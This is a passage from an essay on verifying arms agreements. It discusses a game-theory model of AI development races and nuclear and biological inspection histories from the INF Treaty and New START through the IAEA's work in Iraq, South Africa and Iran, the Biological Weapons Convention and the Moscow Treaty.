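Parties often want to know how capable a rival is, as well as whether it complies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous. Their model has no agreement and no inspectors. Teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

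Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e measures the teams' enmity, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster). Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a higher µ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the levels of safety at which no team could do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, with the same maximum. It can afford to be careful only if it is well ahead. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

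| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces danger wherever danger exists. Information has a separate effect. Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to cut corners. But more information does not always increase the danger, since in the third row complete knowledge is safer than knowing only one's own capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), also finds that information about rivals has opposing effects, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

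Inspection can still make sense, because the dangerous information is about a lab's capability, not its compliance. But one report can contain both. An inspector who describes a lab's training runs in detail may show its rival that the lab kept to the limit, and also that the lab is only two weeks behind. Limiting the report to whether the lab complied would avoid some of this danger. It would also avoid some of the wider security risk that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see in the transparency that arms control requires.

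### Whether trust matters more when interests conflict

Experiments with people suggest that trust matters most when the parties have the most reason to doubt each other. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results from social dilemmas, which are games where each player earns more by defecting but everyone earns more if all cooperate. Players who expected their partners to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves, with a correlation of 0.58. A general tendency to trust people was more weakly correlated with cooperation, at 0.26.

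In this section's notation, they measured conflict by (M − U)/(E − L). A low value means that players gain little from cooperating compared with what they could win by exploiting a partner or lose by being exploited. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.65 in games with a value of 0.33, where interests conflicted more, and 0.45 in games with a value of 0.50. They had too few suitable studies to tell whether the same holds for a general tendency to trust.

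These results are hard to explain with the small model. In a social dilemma E exceeds M, at least in money, so no level of trust should make cooperation the better choice. Many players probably dislike exploiting a cooperative partner, so for them M is larger than E. Some of the correlation may also reflect reverse causation, because people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others are like them. Balliet and Van Lange found no significant difference between studies that asked about expectations before the players chose and studies that asked afterward, but this doesn't rule out reverse causation, because players can decide before they are asked.

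The correlation was weaker between groups than between individuals, at 0.43 against 0.60. Companies and governments are groups, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to agreements on AI. Even so, cooperation between rivals seems to depend more on trust as their conflict gets sharper, which is also when they are likely to trust each other less.

### False alarms and disputed evidence

In the small model, inspectors never accuse an innocent party, and Gan likewise assumes that every finding is true. Suppose instead that inspectors raise a false alarm with probability f while both sides are complying, and that both sides then race. The M − E in the trust formula becomes M − E − f(M − U). A 5 percent yearly risk of a false alarm adds up to about 40 percent over ten years. With the moderate loss and q at 0.9, that raises the required trust t from 0.41 to 0.78. If f reaches 50 percent,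 no amount of trust is enough.

More sensitive inspection can therefore make an agreement worse if it raises f along with q. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party that expects to be accused even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

The model also treats detection as a single event, but evidence has no effect until a government believes it and acts. If inspectors find 95 percent of violations, 90 percent of those findings come in time, and the government acts on 80 percent of the timely ones, then q is only 0.68 and the required t is 0.69. The accused party will usually have an innocent explanation, and a government that dreads returning to a race has a reason to accept it.

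In practice, t and q also depend on each other, although the model assumes they are independent. A government that thinks well of its rival is more likely to excuse ambiguous evidence, so it may respond too late to a real violation. A suspicious government is more likely to respond in time, but it may also restart the race over an innocent mistake.

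## Nuclear agreements that relied on inspection

Nuclear arms control is the best available test of whether rivals can cooperate by verifying each other's claims, without sharing goals. Between 1987 and 2010 the United States signed three major treaties, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia, that let each side's inspectors into the other's missile bases. The United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects a much larger group of states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

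### The INF Treaty

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, such as the Soviet SS-20s that threatened Western Europe and the Pershing IIs that the United States had deployed there in response. The two sides verified the ban in several ways:

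- Declarations. Each side listed its missiles and launchers, along with the places where it kept, made or repaired them. It updated the list every six months and gave notice before it moved or destroyed anything on it.
- Inspections. In the summer of 1988 inspectors compared the lists with what they found at the sites. After that each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year, a number that fell in steps to 10. A team named the site only after landing in the country, and its hosts had nine hours to get it there.
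- Elimination. Inspectors watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles.
- Factory gates. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.
- Satellites. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites. For the first three years the United States could also ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the garage roofs at a base for mobile missiles and display what was inside.

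Votkinsk needed permanent inspectors because it had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar first stage. A satellite can't see into a closed container, so the inspectors at the gate measured containers as they left and X-rayed those large enough to hold an SS-20.

By the deadline of June 1, 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all. The total ban made the inspectors' work easier because finding a single missile would prove a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 they would also have to know about all the others.

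Inspectors could visit only the sites on the lists, which was the treaty's weak point. The Reagan administration first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it retreated when the Soviets seemed ready to agree, partly because American agencies and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, which the treaty banned and no inspection had found. The Soviet Union had supplied the missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without mentioning them in the negotiations.

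### START I and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in 1991, applied the same methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, allowed twelve types of inspection, and kept American inspectors at Votkinsk. The two sides also shared telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The United States chopped up its old B-52 bombers with a 13,000-pound falling blade. It then left the pieces lying in the Arizona desert for three months, which gave Russia time to check the destruction by satellite.

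In July 2009, five months before START I expired, the United States declared 5,916 warheads and Russia 3,897. Under the treaty, each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited the actual number of warheads on missiles. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

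According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the parties had to keep an extensive database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of their weapons, which inspections and exhibitions could confirm. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and that each side told the other how many warheads were on each missile. Ten times a year, inspectors could go to a base at short notice, pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, but inspectors had to be able to count them. Inspectors could also make eight visits a year to sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

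Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but inspecting that many is likely to expose a large violation. If a country secretly puts extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, inspectors who choose missiles at random have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year and a 96 percent chance within three. If the country overloads only one missile in a hundred, the chance is about 10 percent a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* therefore claimed only that the United States could detect "any militarily significant breach".

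New START did not place permanent inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant. The George W. Bush administration had agreed to end permanent inspections there, and Russia refused to restore them. The treaty instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch for it.

Both sides used nearly all the inspections that New START allowed. Each conducted 18 in 2011, the maximum, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By February 1, 2023, there had been 328 inspections, 25,449 notifications, 42 data exchanges and 19 meetings of the treaty's commission, according to official figures in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in an American journal of international law. Inspections stopped in March 2020, just over nine years after the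 treaty took effect, and the combined limit of 36 a year allowed 324 inspections in nine years.

The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and it counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more. These gaps were tolerable because neither side could win a war by exploiting them. In 2012 the Pentagon concluded that even a surprise Russian breakout would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate. In the previous section's model, L was close to U, so inspectors did not need to catch all cheating.

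### Why the INF Treaty and New START ended

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials explained how they thought Russia had disguised the tests. They said Russia had fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometers, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then from a mobile launcher to a shorter range. Each test could pass as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

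Russia replied that the missile's range was below 500 kilometers, and in January 2019 it put the missile's container and launcher on display. American officials stayed away because the display would not reveal how far the missile could fly. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including having missile defense launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty on August 2, 2019. President Trump had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, so he might have wanted to leave even without a Russian violation.

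The United States accused Russia of a violation more than two years before American officials reported that Russia had deployed the missile. If the accusation was right, the United States detected the violation early enough to respond, but diplomacy and sanctions did not change Russia's mind. Several allies wanted more evidence, and NATO as a whole did not declare Russia in violation until December 2018. Inspectors might have convinced these allies sooner than classified American intelligence did.

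The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States tried to resume them, and on August 8 it gave notice of a visit. The next day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. It argued that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, but the United States denied this. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing inspections and failing to hold a meeting of the treaty's commission.

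On February 21, 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, although Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its data, then its routine notifications, and by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. American officials described these steps as lawful countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance. The steps did not achieve this, and they left both sides knowing less about each other's nuclear forces.

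In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Satellites could not confirm so small a margin. Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, warned in an issue brief that without inspections and notifications, each side would gradually lose confidence that the other was observing the warhead limit. By January 2025 the State Department was reporting that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

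In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Since then no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia are still not negotiating a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

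Neither treaty ended because a country had deceived the inspectors. But verification also had a weakness, because inspectors need a government's permission to enter its country, and a government that withdraws permission reduces the chance of detecting its later violations. In the model, a rival can lower q whenever it likes. It cannot do so secretly, so a refusal at least serves as a warning, but the United States had few good responses that it was willing to use.

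### Whether trust came before inspection

At the signing of the INF Treaty, Reagan repeated a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler treats the word "trust" as more than politeness, which is all it would have been if verification was enough.

For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders rejected inspections on their territory as a cover for spying. Gorbachev reversed this policy. His government accepted foreign inspections of its military exercises in September 1986 and American inspectors at Votkinsk a year later. The United States had been asking for inspections for decades, so the change that made them possible must have been mostly in Soviet policy.

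In *Trusting Enemies*, Wheeler (2018) argues that personal contact between Reagan and Gorbachev also mattered. Their meetings in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986 convinced each leader that the other sincerely feared nuclear war and did not mean to attack. Wheeler thinks the two sides needed this trust before they could interpret each other's signals correctly. For example, when Gorbachev unilaterally stopped nuclear testing in 1985, Washington dismissed the move as propaganda.

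Kydd's theory of costly signals reverses the order. He argues that the Soviet Union earned trust through concessions a hostile state would not have made, including the unequal cuts of the INF Treaty and later its withdrawal of troops from Eastern Europe. Both accounts can be partly true, because a leader may need some trust to take a first concession seriously, and that concession may then justify more trust.

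Other scholars doubt that trust explains much. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute Gorbachev's retreat from the Cold War largely to economic decline, which made competing with the West too expensive. Personal warmth was also not enough for a deal at Reykjavik, where the talks collapsed over Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space. The INF Treaty became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to those defenses. He could have done that out of economic need, whether or not he trusted Reagan.

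Later events suggest that accepting inspection takes more trust than continuing it. Reagan left office in 1989 and Gorbachev in 1991, but the inspections they had agreed to continued until 2001. New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, while the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and accused it of violating the INF Treaty. By then the procedures were familiar and each side valued what it learned at the other's bases, so neither needed to think well of the other to keep sending inspectors.

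Even so, continued inspection depended on some minimum belief about the other side's goals. When Russia suspended New START, its Foreign Ministry said that the United States was trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, contrary to the treaty's principles. This argument may have been a pretext for using the treaty as leverage over Ukraine. But a government that believed it would have good reason to keep American inspectors out of its missile bases.

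The minimum shared goal seems to have been to avoid nuclear war. Declarations of that goal are poor evidence that states hold it, or at least that they share anything more. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Five nuclear powers reaffirmed the sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi reaffirmed it in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits.

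### Correct and complete declarations

The treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt with large objects that both sides admitted having. The IAEA has a harder task. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to verify that promise. Each state declares its nuclear material, and the agency must check both that the declaration is correct, meaning everything in it is true, and that it is complete, meaning it omits nothing that should be declared.

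To check correctness, inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site by counting containers, weighing them and analyzing samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The agency looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that means an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Because a state could turn such uranium into a weapon quickly, inspectors are supposed to verify it every month.

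Completeness is much harder to check, as the agency discovered in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they accounted for the declared fuel. But Iraq was working toward a bomb elsewhere on the same site and at other sites it had not declared.

The agency learned the scale of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspections anywhere. Even then, Iraq hid equipment. In June 1991, its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium. Over the following months, inspectors found that Iraq had pursued several methods of enrichment and worked on weapon design. The earlier reports on Tuwaitha were accurate about the declared material but gave other governments almost no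 evidence of whether Iraq wanted a bomb.

South Africa posed the opposite problem, because its government was trying to prove that it had nothing left to hide. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. To check this, inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, estimated how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made, and compared the estimate with what South Africa had declared. They also questioned people who had worked on the bombs, visited the former weapons sites, and saw that South Africa had made its test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

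The figures matched within the usual margin of error, and the agency found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. It needed South Africa's help to reach that conclusion, because the government controlled the records and access to the former staff. A government with the same history and something to hide could have destroyed the records and kept the staff quiet. South Africa's cooperation was therefore itself evidence, and it came from a government that no longer wanted the weapons.

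In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a further, optional agreement meant to make incomplete declarations easier to detect. States that accept it must also report uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that involves no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. To hide a bomb program, a state would then have to falsify many kinds of information that inspectors can compare.

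For a state without the Additional Protocol, the International Atomic Energy Agency concludes at most that declared nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. For a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material has remained in peaceful use, but only after a long evaluation. Even then, it reports that it has found no indication of undeclared activity, since a search cannot prove that there was none.

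### Iran from the 2015 agreement to late 2026

Iran had a record of incomplete declarations. In 2002 an opposition group exposed its enrichment site at Natanz, and in 2009 Western leaders revealed another, built inside a mountain at Fordow. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. Iran has always said its program is peaceful.

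Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. It shipped most of its stockpile abroad, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, and began applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors also monitored uranium production and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which made a secret plant harder to supply. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, the agreement set out a procedure for settling the dispute within 24 days. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

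The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. He complained that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. He also said that the deal rested on "a giant fiction" that Iran's government wanted only peaceful nuclear energy. Inspecting Iran's centrifuges could not have resolved his main objection, which concerned Iran's goals.

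The agreement's defenders reply that they distrusted Iran's goals too, and that the agreement was designed with that in mind. If Iran did want a bomb, having limits and inspectors was better than having neither. Events after 2018 support this argument. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for weapons.

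On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a previously undeclared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States later joined in. IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that had not been attacked, but not to the bombed ones. By then, the UN Security Council's earlier restrictions on Iran had come back into force (Iran Watch, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

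According to the IAEA's report of November 13, 2026, inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September but still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check the declaration. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency did not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contained nuclear material.

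Iran's stockpile has become just as uncertain. The IAEA's figure is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, but inspectors have been unable to verify it since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At 60 percent, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little more than ten significant quantities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

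The two sides explain the lack of access differently. At the IAEA's November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says talks on inspections cannot proceed while Trump threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. A year earlier, its ambassador had blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the situation (Najafi (2025), *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). Iran has also asked the agency to keep its information confidential and has protested against an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program.

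Both explanations could be true. A government would keep inspectors out if it were hiding uranium, but also if it feared that a report on the uranium's location would help an attacker choose where to bomb next. Verification requires a party to reveal what it has, which is reasonable only if it believes the others will not use the information to attack. That belief is about the others' goals, and Iran now has little reason to hold it, whatever it intends to do with its uranium.

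### What inspectors left to judgment

In each case inspectors established facts about equipment or material. Governments still had to judge what the other side wanted to do with it.

| Case | What inspectors established | What governments had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Both sides destroyed the missiles they had declared. | Whether either would want such missiles again once inspections ended |
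| New START | The missiles they inspected carried the declared number of warheads. | Whether the other side would go on admitting inspectors, and what it planned for its stored warheads |
| Iraq before 1991 | The declared fuel was where it should be. | Whether Iraq wanted a bomb and was building one elsewhere |
| South Africa | The declared uranium matched what the plant could have produced. | Whether the government's renunciation of nuclear weapons was sincere |
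| Iran, 2016–2018 | Iran kept the main limits on enrichment. | What it would do when the limits expired |
| Iran, late 2026 | Almost nothing about the bombed sites or the enriched uranium | Whether Iran is hiding material, protecting it from attack, or both |

How much weight governments give to inspectors' findings depends on what they think the inspected country intends. In 1993 the IAEA found no sign that South Africa was hiding anything, and other governments accepted the finding. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators eventually confirmed that the agency had been right. Washington had some reason to doubt the agency's finding, since Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, while South Africa had opened its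 records. But once Washington had decided what Saddam Hussein wanted, the lack of evidence could not persuade it that Iraq had no program.

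## Arms agreements and alliances without inspection

Some arms agreements have had no inspectors of their own. The governments relied on one another's declared intentions or believed they wanted the same thing. The main examples are the ban on biological weapons, the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and 1992, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002. The United States and its closest allies trust one another even more, since they share secrets and weapons that could do one another great harm. How strongly these cases support trust in goals depends on whether the parties gave up anything they wanted to keep.

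### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia still does.

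The negotiators left out inspections for several reasons. The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. American officials doubted that inspectors would find much, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. They also thought a Soviet violation would do the United States little harm. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, after a review concluded that they were unreliable in battle and that American nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. The United States could therefore sign without much trust in Soviet goals.

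Soviet planners valued the weapons more highly. Soon after signing the convention, their government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that hid much of a weapons program. Biopreparat and military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Former Soviet scientists later said that many of them had assumed the United States was secretly doing the same. The United States had kept Nixon's promise to give up the weapons, but the Soviet government had no way to verify this.

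Other governments learned of the program slowly. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The US government first reported Soviet violations to Congress in January 1984. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed its existence in April 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Foreign scientists then visited Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

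The dispute continues. The U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and still has an offensive one. Russia denies this, but its military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and its annual declarations on biodefense consistently report "nothing new to declare". In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) accused Russia of acting in bad faith and spreading disinformation. The council voted down Russia's request for an investigation, so each government still relies on its own intelligence about the other.

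CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared. The convention probably did help make the weapons disreputable. But most governments may never have wanted them, and the promise did not stop some of those that did want them. South Africa, like the Soviet Union, ran a secret program while it was a member.

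### Talks on verifying the convention

In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention appointed a committee of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. It examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts considered each measure's cost, its risk to commercial secrets, and whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work. They reported in September 1993 that some of the measures would strengthen the convention, but that none was enough by itself.

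UN inspectors in Iraq soon used one of those measures, trade data, to find that the country had imported about 39 tons of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. However, few governments would voluntarily accept the sweeping inspections that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq.

From 1995 to 2001 the BWC's members negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. A March 2001 draft would have had an international organization regularly visit declared laboratories and plants and investigate suspicious ones. In July the George W. Bush administration rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and business. Critics, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the decision undermined efforts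 to stop the spread of biological weapons.

The administration was right that inspectors could easily miss a small secret laboratory. But the Soviet program was large, and even a low chance of detection adds up over the years. If inspectors had had a 10 percent chance of exposing the program each year, they would have had an 83 percent chance over 17 years. That risk might have deterred some of the work.

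Whether the Biological Weapons Convention bans a project depends on the project's purpose, which is harder to verify than its equipment. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a small germ plant in Nevada to learn how easily terrorists could do so, and had copied a Soviet germ bomb. The United States said both projects were defensive. An inspector who correctly listed all the equipment would still have had to judge what the agencies wanted it for.

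The members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to discuss it and six other topics. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have objected to parts of its draft report in recent sessions. In August 2026, according to CBW Events, the United States also raised questions about whether any verification arrangements would be legally binding. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, but agreement on any part lapses if they do not accept the whole. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on exports of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested.

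The group has one session left, scheduled for December 7 to 11, before it reports to a conference in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, the convention will not immediately gain inspectors. The draft would create another group to continue discussing verification.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On September 27, 1991, five weeks after a failed coup against Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up many of its tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use in battle. It would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles. It would also remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, destroying some and storing the rest.

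Gorbachev answered on October 5. He promised to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off its ships and submarines. In January 1992 Yeltsin added that Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical weapons and half of those for aircraft and air defense. Neither side signed anything or agreed to inspections as part of these promises, which became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Gorbachev had replied within eight days, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate.

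The speed mattered because the Soviet Union was breaking apart. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as a top concern in Moscow, and Washington also feared that they might fall into the wrong hands. By May 1992 Russia had withdrawn the remaining tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics to its own territory.

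The United States scrapped about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads and took roughly 500 weapons off ships and submarines. The two sides together are commonly estimated to have withdrawn about 17,000 weapons from service, most of them Soviet. The figure is uncertain because Moscow never published how many it started with. Outside estimates of that number in 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000.

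Russia says it has carried out nearly all of its promises, but American officials have said since 2004 that it may have kept nuclear warheads for its ground forces. They cannot call this a treaty violation because the promises were political, not legal. The U.S. State Department generally reserves the words "violation" and "compliance" for legal obligations and uses "adherence" for political promises.

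Nobody outside the Russian government knows how many tactical nuclear warheads Russia has left. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, put the number at up to 2,000 in March 2026, while the Federation of American Scientists estimates 1,477. The State Department has seen no sign of a large increase. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary responsible for arms control, nevertheless called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" in February.

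In 1991 each government had good evidence for believing that the other wanted these weapons under secure control, because a stolen warhead would have endangered Moscow at least as much as Washington. But Russia could have secured its weapons by locking them in a bunker instead of destroying them, and satellites cannot count warheads in a bunker. The initiatives therefore succeeded where the two governments' interests clearly overlapped, but it is still uncertain whether Russia fully carried them out where it had a reason to keep weapons.

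### The Moscow Treaty

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. Bush would have been content with a handshake agreement but conceded to Vladimir Putin's wish for a formal treaty, according to HeraldNet's *U.S., Russia sign nuclear-arms reduction pact*. They signed it in Moscow on May 24, 2002. "Russia's a friend and that's the new thinking," Bush said, quoted in PBS NewsHour's *U.S.-Russia Sign Landmark Nuclear Arms Agreement* (2002).

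The treaty was about three pages long. Richard Perle, a longtime opponent of arms control, told a columnist in the Lawrence Journal-World (2002) that "agreements between friends should be short." Bush made the same point to the Senate, saying that the two countries no longer needed a treaty to regulate every step they took, as treaties based on suspicion had done.

The brevity left large gaps. The treaty did not define which warheads counted or set a schedule for reductions, and Russia never said conclusively how it would make its cuts. The limit applied only on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, and either side could leave on three months' notice. The United States could store the warheads it removed and put them back on missiles later. Russia wanted both sides to destroy removed warheads, so it evidently did not think friendship made stored ones harmless.

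The treaty also had no inspections of its own. During the negotiations, American officials were open to some verification, though less elaborate than START I's, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In the end they relied on START I, which remained in force until December 2009. Because START I counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, its inspections could not prove that a country's actual total had fallen below 2,200.

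For 14 months after START I expired, the United States and Russia had no inspections. When New START took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and the United States 1,800. New START counted warheads slightly differently from the Moscow Treaty, but both figures were well below the Moscow Treaty's limit, and inspectors could begin checking them. The declarations and inspections would probably have exposed a large violation, if intelligence agencies had not found it first.

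Neither side seems to have cheated, but this is weak evidence for the friendship Bush described. He had announced the American cuts before there was a treaty and said the United States would make them without one if necessary. Russia's missiles were aging, and it was short of money to replace them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative noted that Russia even needed American help to dismantle its surplus weapons securely. Relations deteriorated badly over the decade, especially after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, yet both countries kept to the limit. Bush was right that neither country wanted the extra warheads enough to cheat, even though he was wrong about the friendship, or at least about how long it would last.

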